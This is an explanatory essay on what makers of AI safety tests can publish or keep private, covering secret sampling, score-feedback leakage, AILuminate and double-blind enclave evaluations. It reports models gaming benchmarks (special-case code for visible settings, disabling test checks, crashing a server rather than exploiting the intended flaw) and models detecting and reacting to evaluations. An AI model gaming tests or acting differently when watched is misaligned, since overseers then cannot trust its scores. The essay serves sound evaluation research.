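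This developer cares only about average costs, but one that dislikes risk has another reason to spread its effort. Suppose it can either fix five hazards completely or halve the failures on all ten. Under a secret draw, the expected score is 50 percent either way, but with five complete repairs the score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, while with ten half-repairs it would reliably be near 50. Whether spreading the effort is better for users depends on the hazards, but it is better if attackers look for a model's weakest point.

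A design record can work like the announcement or like the secret draw. If it lists ten hazards and states that each version of the test samples four, a developer has no reason to neglect any of them. If it instead shows that the test never covers six of them, a developer learns which ones to ignore. Known exclusions are therefore the most useful entry both to someone looking for gaps and to someone gaming the test. The bank would learn about a gap in the fraud test from the note that every request states the fraud openly, but a developer would also learn that disguised fraud isn't tested.

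If the makers hid the note, the bank would lose the warning and the test still couldn't detect the problem. They would do better to add some disguised requests and keep the requests' wording secret.

### Making a secret draw credible

Strategic classification theory is about people who change their behaviour to get past a known rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with 100 possible scores, where anyone with 50 or more is qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth, without making the person better qualified.

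If each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth, unqualified people at 48 and 49 would pay to reach a cut-off of 50. A cut-off of 52 keeps them out, because even someone at 49 would have to spend as much as acceptance is worth, but qualified people at 50 and 51 then have to pay to reach it. The assessor could instead publish a lottery that accepts nobody at 48 or below, a third of people at 49, two-thirds at 50, and everyone at 51 or above. Nobody would gain by paying for extra points, because each point would raise the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is no more than the point costs.

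With one person at each score, the lottery makes two-thirds of a mistake on average. The cut-off of 52 makes no mistakes but leads people to waste effort worth one acceptance, which is a greater loss. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about the effort manipulation takes, the most efficient rule always leaves nobody a reason to manipulate their score.

In both this model and the coin-toss model, everyone knows the rules of the lottery and only the outcome is secret, as in the proposal to publish a test's design and hide its items. But the assessor has to keep the promise to use the lottery. Once nobody is manipulating their score, a plain cut-off at 50 would be more accurate, so the assessor is tempted to switch to it. People who expect the switch will start manipulating their scores again. Test makers who promise to test a random four of ten hazards face a similar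 temptation to test the four most dangerous every time, and developers who expect this will fix only those.

Braverman and Garg assume that effort never leads to real improvement, which is reasonable for make-work jobs but not for all safety training. If a developer reads that a test covers phishing, users benefit if it teaches its model to recognise phishing, but not if it only teaches the model to react to the test's usual phrasing. In the second case, even the four announced hazards in the example would remain partly unfixed. Truong and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which secrecy backfires. A hidden rule can be less accurate than a public one when the assessor misjudges what people believe about it, and groups that pool their results can work out more of the rule than others can.

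### Programs written to fit the specification

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a system can read a test's specification. Its two suites contain 22 tasks, ten in scientific computing and twelve in cryptography, in which a language model writes programs for a graphics chip. The score depends mainly on speed, and neither suite is a safety test.

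Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on these tasks in rounds. In each round, the model received the specification, the best program so far, and that program's results on a few visible settings, such as three problem sizes. The software kept a new version only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a setting held out from the search.

In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the original on the visible settings. Sixteen of these speedups, or 30 percent, didn't carry over to the held-out setting. Nobody had told the models to game the test. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 made a program eight times faster by adding a special route for what it called "the benchmark case". On the held-out setting, the program ran at 90 percent of the original's speed. The specification had forbidden building the setting's value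 into the program as a constant. The program contained no such constant, but it read the value while running and then switched to the special route.

Nine of the 16 programs favoured the visible settings in this way. Two gave wrong answers in code that the search had never run, and three used a general approach that suited only the visible data. The last two were harmless because the hardware was already near its limit, so no program could have shown much gain. That leaves 14 real failures out of 53, or 26 percent. A language model did the grading, and a second model, without access to the first's grades, agreed on whether there was gaming in 18 of 21 cases.

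### What removing the disclosure changed

Three of the twelve cryptography specifications revealed the held-out setting by mistake. In each of these tasks, at least one model wrote special-case code for that setting. Four such programs passed the held-out check and counted as successes, so the 30 percent figure understates the problem.

Gallego then reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. The table gives each program's speed on the held-out setting as a multiple of the original's, and whether the program contained code written for that setting.

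| Task | Model | Speed with disclosure | Special code | Speed without disclosure | Special code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | No | 15.95 | No |
| Keccak | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30 | Yes | 11.01 | No |
| Keccak | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 | Yes | 10.53 | No |
| Kyber | Opus 4.7 | Wrong answers | No | 2.29 | No |
| Kyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | No | 2.17 | No |
| Kyber | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | Yes | 0.68 | No |
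| WOTS | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | No | 16.82 | No |
| WOTS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 | Yes | 20.32 | No |
| WOTS | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | No | 20.79 | Yes |

All four cases of special code disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure, but one new case appeared. GPT-5.5 prepared for a range of sizes that included the hidden one, which is a standard size in public cryptography. It tuned the program equally well for all of them, so this wasn't gaming. The overall pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it.

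Gallego's main evidence that the disclosure inflated a score comes from Kyber, where the held-out setting requires different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program went from more than twice the original speed to about two-thirds of it. But the other two models went from failing to passing on the same task, and there was only one run for each combination. The experiment is good evidence that models will use a disclosed setting, but only weak evidence of how much this raises scores.

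The disclosure also revealed more than most design records would. It was more like publishing one of a safety test's hidden prompts than describing what the test covers. It would still be risky to write only that the Kyber task has a held-out modulus (a number used in the arithmetic), because only a handful of moduli are in standard use and a program could handle each one as a special case. If the held-out setting were a problem size drawn from 100,000 possibilities, saying that the size was held out would reveal almost nothing. Gallego proves a version of this for programs that hard-code particular values.

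For safety tests, this suggests that makers can safely publish dimensions with too many values to prepare for one by one, such as the exact wording of a request. Language has far fewer values, but the makers may want developers to prepare for all of them. If a design mentions English and Spanish and a developer trains its model equally well in both, the bank's customers benefit. Having many possible values doesn't protect a test against general shortcuts, though. For example, a model can refuse every message containing "phishing", whatever the rest of the message says.

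### What scores give away

A developer can also learn about a hidden test from its own results. Gallego measures this feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether a new version beat the old one. Suppose a test has N items drawn at random and its makers have released k bits in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the score exceeds the model's true average over all such items by no more than

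r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ),

where B is the range of possible scores. When k is large, this limit grows as the square root of k/N, so four times as much feedback doubles it and four times as many items halves it.

The table shows the formula's results for the fraud test after a developer has tested ten versions of its model. Scores range from 0 to 100, and the confidence level is 95 percent.

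| Feedback on each version | Limit on inflation with 100 items | Limit with 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it beat the previous best | 23 points | 12 points |
| The number of refusals | 50 points | 28 points |
| The result for every item | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These are worst-case limits rather than predictions, and most developers would gain much less. But the danger is practical as well as theoretical. With 48 items and only six yes-or-no answers, a deliberate strategy can raise the score by at least 3 points on average, and by about 14 in simulations, without improving true performance. These gains assume conditions very favourable to the person gaming the test.

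A developer gets more feedback with every submission, but a description can reveal something before the first one. The formula holds even if the developer knows exactly how the makers drew the items, so publishing the selection procedure doesn't raise the limit. But it assumes the developer doesn't know which items were drawn, so it doesn't cover a disclosure like the one in the Kyber task. Reporting fewer scores wouldn't undo such a disclosure.

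The formula also covers only part of what people mean by gaming. It compares the score with the model's average on items of the same kind, so a developer who trained only on plain requests for help with fraud could mislead the bank without inflating the score by Gallego's measure. Adding more plain requests to the test would limit what a developer could learn from the scores, but it would not prevent this kind of gaming.

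### What models learn about tests from text

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If published documentation improved this ability, it could affect scores even if the developer did not intend to game the test.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to judge which of 500 conversations were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Twenty-four models did better than chance.

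Much of this ability came from recognizing format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which exam-like wording no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test, the best score fell to 0.622. Two models that had done fairly well, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fell to about chance because they treated almost anything in a benchmark's format as a test. A model can learn that format from the test items, so hiding the design record wouldn't remove the clue.

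Nayan and colleagues also added different statements to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Averaged over 35 models, compliance was 18.0 percent with the original requests, 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. Since the models were at least as careful when told that the situation was real as when told about a grader, this isn't good evidence that they behave well only when they expect to be graded.

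It is unclear where models pick up this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared successive versions of Olmo, an open model whose training stages are public. The internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use was present before the model learned to follow instructions, and it grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning, the stage where the model learns from example answers. The earliest stage uses large amounts of general text, so the signal could come from published benchmarks and papers about them, or from many other texts.

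*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes training models on invented documents, which claimed that language models add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when researchers are evaluating them. Tim Hua and colleagues had earlier trained a model to behave this way.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, extended the idea beyond coding. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they think they are in an evaluation. They then trained the model further to discourage it from discussing evaluations in its written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model added the symbol.

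| Prompts | No extra instruction | Told it is an X100 model | Also told it is in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 89.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests | 0.0 | 2.6 | 93.9 |
| WildChat, real conversations | 7.7 | 14.8 | 62.1 |

The model learned a rule about evaluations and applied it to itself. It was good at recognizing exam questions, but it added the symbol less often to harmful requests from safety tests than to real conversations. The documents totaled about 90 million tokens (words or parts of words) and described how fictional models behave, not how any real benchmark works. A single datasheet is far shorter, although a popular benchmark can also be the subject of many papers. The later training also included benchmark answers, so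 the figures in the table don't show the effect of the documents alone.

*Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer*, a 2026 study by Katharina Deckenbach and others, addresses the question about published designs more directly. Donnelly and colleagues cite it as evidence that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make models behave more safely even when they don't mention being in a test. If so, widely read documentation could raise safety scores with no sign of it in a model's reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues also cite research in which adding or removing statements of test awareness in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

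If a model doesn't say it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. When the UK AI Security Institute questioned models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in an evaluation in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Donnelly and colleagues tried three ways of detecting unspoken awareness from a model's internal activity, and none worked reliably.

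Researchers could test whether one benchmark's documentation makes it easier to game by training copies of a model on the benchmark's design record, its items, both or neither, then comparing each copy's score with its behaviour in realistic use. That would separate the effect of the design from that of the items, which these studies can't do.

### Why nobody can identify gaming without knowing the intent

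Keeping a test's purpose secret would create a different problem, because recognizing cheating depends on knowing that purpose. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its makers implemented it. NIST's *Background* to their findings explains that a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that its solution is unwelcome, since "the violation of the evaluator's intent" is what matters for the measurement.

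Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model finds information that gives away the answer, for example by searching the web for a walkthrough. Models solved tasks this way in at least 0.3 percent of the Center's logs for Cybench, a set of security challenges. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task, as when one crashed a server instead of exploiting the specified flaw. In at least 0.2 percent of logs for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the model passed by disabling the checks.

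Telling these cases apart from legitimate solutions required knowing what the tasks were for. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the Center had several language models read each log alongside a list of known ways to cheat and, where available, the intended solution. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers had been flagging legitimate solutions to security challenges as unintended, and became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions.

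The Center also found that its rules didn't match its intentions. In the test where models had crashed the server, the instructions prohibited looking up further details about the flaw online. But the Center considered it reasonable to download the target software's source code, as a human researcher would. It also hadn't told models that they must use the specified flaw to cause the outcome. It rewrote the instructions to allow the download and to count a crash by other means as a failure. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from the reviewers.

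This supports recording intent more than publishing it, since the Center's reviewers could have used a private document. Publication matters when other people run or check the test. During its investigation, the Center learned from logs posted by other evaluators that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others had not. It relied on the logs because it had found no clear statement of the preferred set-up in the benchmark's documentation. NIST suggests that public specifications would let other researchers propose corrections when they find new loopholes. It is more cautious about worked solutions, which it suggests developers could share only on request. It also suggests scoring checks that are hidden from the model.

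Gallego's results depend on stated intent in the same way. The program with a special route for the benchmark case would be excellent for someone who needed only that case. It counts as gaming because the specification required a program that worked in general.

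## Which parts of a safety test can be published and which kept private?

The makers of a safety test can usually publish its purpose, definitions, scoring rules, coverage figures and a sample of its prompts. They can keep the other prompts private, along with the model that judges the responses. AILuminate, a large safety benchmark, works roughly like this. A pilot in August 2026 also hid the prompts from the company whose model was being tested. Under both arrangements, most outsiders cannot check for themselves whether the hidden prompts fit the published purpose.

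### Five tests and what they reveal

Truong and colleagues illustrate their proposal with five tests. The first is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The second is NIST's testing of face recognition software that companies submit to it. The third is SEAL, a set of leaderboards for skills such as coding and mathematics, run by Scale AI, which also sells training data. The fourth is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public chat with two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The fifth is HELM, the broad Stanford benchmark.

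| Test | What its makers publish | What they keep private |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Specifications, reasons for testing each skill, validation studies | Current questions |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Protocols, error measures, detailed results | Test images, often even after the test ends |
| SEAL | Broad subject areas and general methods | Prompts and scoring thresholds |
| Chatbot Arena | The ranking rule, and past prompts, responses and votes | Nothing permanently, but nobody knows the next prompts until users write them |
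| HELM | Prompts, responses, scoring programs, known limitations | Some medical items |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal. The College Board, which runs it, publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades in different demographic groups, so outsiders can judge the exam without seeing this year's questions. NIST is trusted partly because it has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI has a commercial stake, and Truong and colleagues warn that the training data it sells to clients may resemble the tasks in its tests.

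On Chatbot Arena, developers know the ranking rule and can tune their models to it. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. Truong and colleagues conclude that test makers should hide aggregation rules and reporting protocols as well as prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their call for a public design. Hiding the ranking rule wouldn't have stopped Meta from picking the best of 27 results. A public limit on the number of versions would have worked better.

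Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden safety test is harder to keep secret than a school exam. Students remember only a few questions, but evaluators testing a commercial model usually have to send every prompt in full to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it and later train on it. Each use can therefore make the test less secret, so its makers have to keep replacing the prompts.

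Safety tests also lack the SAT's best evidence, which the College Board gets by comparing scores with students' grades a year later. The makers of the fraud test have no record of which chatbots went on to help fraudsters, so even if they published their entire design, they would have little proof that a high score means less fraud.

### What AILuminate publishes

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from MLCommons in partnership with the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and defamation. Suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set.

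| Part of AILuminate | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Definitions of the 12 hazards and rules for judging responses | Everyone |
| Practice prompts (12,000) | Everyone for 10 percent, others on request |
| Official prompts (12,000) and reserve prompts | MLCommons and those it trusts with them |
| Judge models, their training data and the rule for combining their verdicts | MLCommons |
| The formula for grades | Everyone |
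| Official results | Everyone for the grades, but developers get no log of individual prompts |

MLCommons' own pages are inconsistent about the second row. MLCommons calls all 12,000 practice prompts public in its overview, but Ghosh and colleagues say that people have to request most of them.

Raters could use the published rules to settle many arguments about scoring. The rules class fraud as a nonviolent crime. A response may describe such a crime but fails if it enables, encourages or endorses one. Raters should assume good intentions when a prompt or response is truly ambiguous, so the misleading but legal sales letter would probably pass.

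Ghosh and colleagues also disclose what the test leaves out. It uses single messages, so it misses scams that unfold over a conversation. It doesn't cover bias or expert attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular model. The prompts also follow American cultural norms. MLCommons acknowledges in its FAQ that a system could avoid hazardous responses without being useful, though it considers such systems rare.

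The paper's appendix lists ways a benchmark can mislead, with possible remedies and whether MLCommons adopted each one. The remedies for prompts that don't reflect real use include collecting prompts from deployed systems and inviting them from the wider community. MLCommons marked both as not adopted. The list is closer to a record of rejected alternatives than anything in the documentation forms, but it doesn't include reasons.

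A bank still couldn't tell from these documents whether AILuminate tests disguised fraud. Half the prompts represent "naive" users, who ask directly for something harmful. The other half represent "knowledgeable" users, who add a misleading context, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but can still name the fraud in their request. The bank would have to read the practice prompts to find out whether the test includes anything like the letter to pensioners.

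MLCommons keeps the judge secret because a developer could otherwise install it as a filter, block every response it would fail, and get a perfect score. That is a good reason, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the judge, which Ghosh and colleagues believe is the largest source of error. They tuned it to avoid passing unsafe responses, so it wrongly fails many safe ones. The grades partly correct for this because they compare each system with reference models scored by the same judge. If the reference score were 2 percent unsafe responses, a system with between 1 and 3 percent would be graded "Good" and one with 6 percent or more would be graded "Poor".

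### Do practice and official scores differ?

A system trained on the practice prompts should score higher on them than on the official ones. MLCommons discourages such training and says it balanced the two sets so that a system should score similarly on both. It asks developers to get in touch if their grades differ significantly, but there don't seem to be public figures on how often the grades differ or by how much.

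With sets this large, even a small difference between a model's two scores would be informative. If a model gives unsafe responses to 2 percent of all prompts of this kind, chance alone would rarely make its two overall scores differ by more than about 0.35 percentage points. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts in each set, that limit is about 1.2 points. MLCommons could publish these differences for every model without revealing any prompts.

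Matching scores would be good evidence that a developer hadn't overfitted to the practice set, but not that the test measures what it should. Both sets come from the same pool and share its gaps. If the pool has no examples of disguised fraud, a model could score the same on both sets and still write the letter to pensioners.

MLCommons also plans to replace prompts as they lose their ability to distinguish between models. For its "Continuous Prompt Stewardship System", MLCommons (2026) promises to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why it was included. Whenever the set changes, software will recalculate the balance between hazards, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language. Human reviewers will assess responses to prompts that are difficult for the judge model. Test makers who followed that policy would have had a reason to keep the fraud test's disguised requests. MLCommons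 was still building the first parts of the system in 2026.

MLCommons supports its approach with scores from BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, against a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the appendix to the AILuminate paper contains a pre-release version of what appears to be the same questionnaire, which is a reason to treat the comparison with some caution.

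### How the double-blind pilot worked

When MLCommons tests a commercial model over the internet, the official prompts reach the developer's servers, and only an agreement stops the developer from keeping them. The usual alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but companies rarely do this because the weights are so valuable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep both the prompts and the weights private.

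The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment in a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory. Even the owner of the computer can't read the contents. The chip also computes a hash of the software inside and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, so people elsewhere can check which software is running. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code for running the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any scoring code.
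2. One side launches the enclave. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests the signed hash and compares it with the one it expects.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together, they can exchange dummy versions of the model or test to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their real files. They can black out trade secrets in their code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
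7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software for exchanging and approving files, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts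 or the responses.

In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's institute used only public material, namely an old model called GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had something to protect. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account, Google received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show how safe Gemini is, because nobody published a safety score.

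Trask and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's shortcomings. Google couldn't run Gemini with open-source components alone, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and the approved list didn't cover all of it. AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that they get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services sign and verify the report that contains the hash.

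These weaknesses matter because Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. The pilot therefore reduced AVERI's need to trust Google but did not remove it.

### What an enclave can't check

An enclave keeps the prompts hidden from the developer, but it doesn't show that they match their stated purpose. The signed hash identifies only the software that ran. If the makers of the fraud test uploaded their 100 plain requests as a test of disguised fraud, every check in the procedure would still pass, and the developer couldn't object because it couldn't read the requests.

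AVERI could read the prompts in the pilot, so it could have compared them with AILuminate's published standard, but Trask and colleagues don't report such a comparison. AVERI would have been an imperfect judge, because its representatives belonged to the working groups that wrote the hazard definitions.

Enclaves could make some audits of hidden tests easier. An outside auditor might upload a program that counts near-copies or searches for words like "phishing", run it on the hidden prompts, and release only the totals. That could detect repetition like AdvBench's without exposing any items. But such a program finds only the faults the auditor thought to look for. Blodgett and colleagues found many of the problems in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet by reading the items, including some that nobody would have thought to search for.

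### Ways to reveal part of a test

Outsiders can learn a lot about what a hidden test leaves out from a random sample of its prompts. AILuminate's public sample has about 1,200 prompts, or roughly 100 per hazard if it is evenly spread. If 100 prompts drawn at random for one hazard contain no disguised requests, such requests probably make up less than 3 percent of the prompts for that hazard. If all 1,000 practice prompts for that hazard contain none, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent. These estimates hold only if the test's makers didn't choose the prompts to make a good impression, so they should state how they drew them.

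A small published sample would miss most of the repetition in a test set. If every request in the full set had exactly one near-copy, only about one in ten of the requests in a 10 percent sample would have its copy there too. The makers would need to measure repetition in the full set and publish the result.

Coverage statistics reveal less about the wording of prompts than a sample does, and can show a gap just as clearly. The fraud test's makers could state in one line that it contains 100 open requests and no disguised ones, all in English. AILuminate's figure of 1,000 official prompts on nonviolent crimes is less useful, because that category includes fraud, theft, drugs and hacking. More detailed counts depend on good labels. MLCommons required its suppliers to label each prompt's language and type of user, but only encouraged labels for ambiguity and rhetorical style, so it may be unable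 to count disguised requests without going through the prompts again.

Makers can also publish prompts after they stop using them. Chatbot Arena comes close to this, because nobody knows its prompts in advance but researchers can study them later. MLCommons has reserved the right to publish AILuminate's prompts and could do so as it retires them. Delayed release lets auditors check old scores properly, but it can come too late for buyers. A bank that chose its chatbot in March might not learn until December that the test had no disguised requests. NIST, by contrast, often keeps its face images secret indefinitely.

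For tests that must stay hidden, trusted auditors with full access are the best substitute for public scrutiny. They can read every item, as Blodgett and colleagues did, and publish the kinds of fault they find without revealing the prompts. But keeping auditors independent is difficult. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Either arrangement could also work for benchmark makers.

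From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. These audits will cover compliance with the law, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without checking whether the hidden tests the company relies on measure what their makers claim.

### The arguments for full openness and full secrecy

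Truong and colleagues also describe the case against their compromise. Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias, and that secrecy favours whoever has privileged access. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new items. OpenAI took this approach with Evals, a public collection of tests launched in 2023, and offered access to GPT-4 in return for good contributions.

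The best evidence for publishing test items is that audits such as the one of MSSBench depended on having them. Publishing items also lets people with little money or influence check a test, whereas there are few trusted auditors, and AVERI needed Google's cooperation for its pilot.

People who favour full secrecy care more that a score reflects how a model handles new problems than that outsiders can reproduce it. Models can memorise almost anything a test's makers publish, and developers can tune a model to a detailed enough description of the test. But a secret test can be badly designed, and its makers may miss flaws that outsiders would notice.

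Someone could also use material from a safety test to cause harm, and the danger varies a lot between topics. A fraudster learns nothing from a plain request for a phishing email, but a scoring rubric for a question about weapons might contain the correct answer. Even a recipe without answers could be risky if experts used it to list the steps an attacker is most likely to get wrong. On dangerous topics, makers could publish the broad areas they covered and show the details only to vetted reviewers.

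Methods that automatically improve jailbreak prompts are risky to publish, whatever topic the prompts cover. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tool from the company PRISM Eval that searches for jailbreaks. In a preliminary analysis, the effectiveness of its prompts rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. An attacker could use such a tool to exploit the same weaknesses a tester would use it to find. That result doesn't show how much a written description would help an attacker, since the tool itself does the searching. Test makers could therefore explain what a test using the tool measures and which hazards it covers without releasing the tool.

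Results can be sensitive too. In a draft jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons leaves out the names of the models it tested, which makes it harder for attackers to pick the weakest one. But this also means that a customer, such as a bank, can't use the results to avoid that model.

Confidential testing is most useful where the test content is dangerous. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect it to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. Outsiders will probably never read many of those prompts, so someone other than the people who wrote them needs to check them before anyone relies on the scores.

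### What official guidance asks for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance advises them to mention an evaluation's purpose when they report the results. It also recommends that they explain their choice of tasks and metrics, compare the test with similar ones, and discuss the trade-offs in its design. When they adjust prompts or settings, they should record which versions they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final one.

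That last recommendation calls for the kind of record the fraud test lacked. But most of the advice is about keeping records, not publishing them. The network asks for a few details alongside the results, such as the uncertainty in a score and any signs that the model knew it was being tested. An evaluator could follow most of the guidance and still publish very little about the test's design.

The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it is meant for evaluators who use existing tests. It excludes refusal testing and building new tests, so it doesn't directly apply to the makers of tests like HarmBench or AILuminate, though they could still use its advice on defining what they measure.

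The network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. It also tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, which they can't do with a hidden test unless its makers give permission. The network doesn't explain how to choose between secrecy and inspection.

The network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards institute, for more detail on setting objectives and matching tests to them. It takes three principles from that document: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should be reasonable.

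The network also points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. A hidden test can meet that requirement only if its makers rerun it themselves or share the prompts with someone else.
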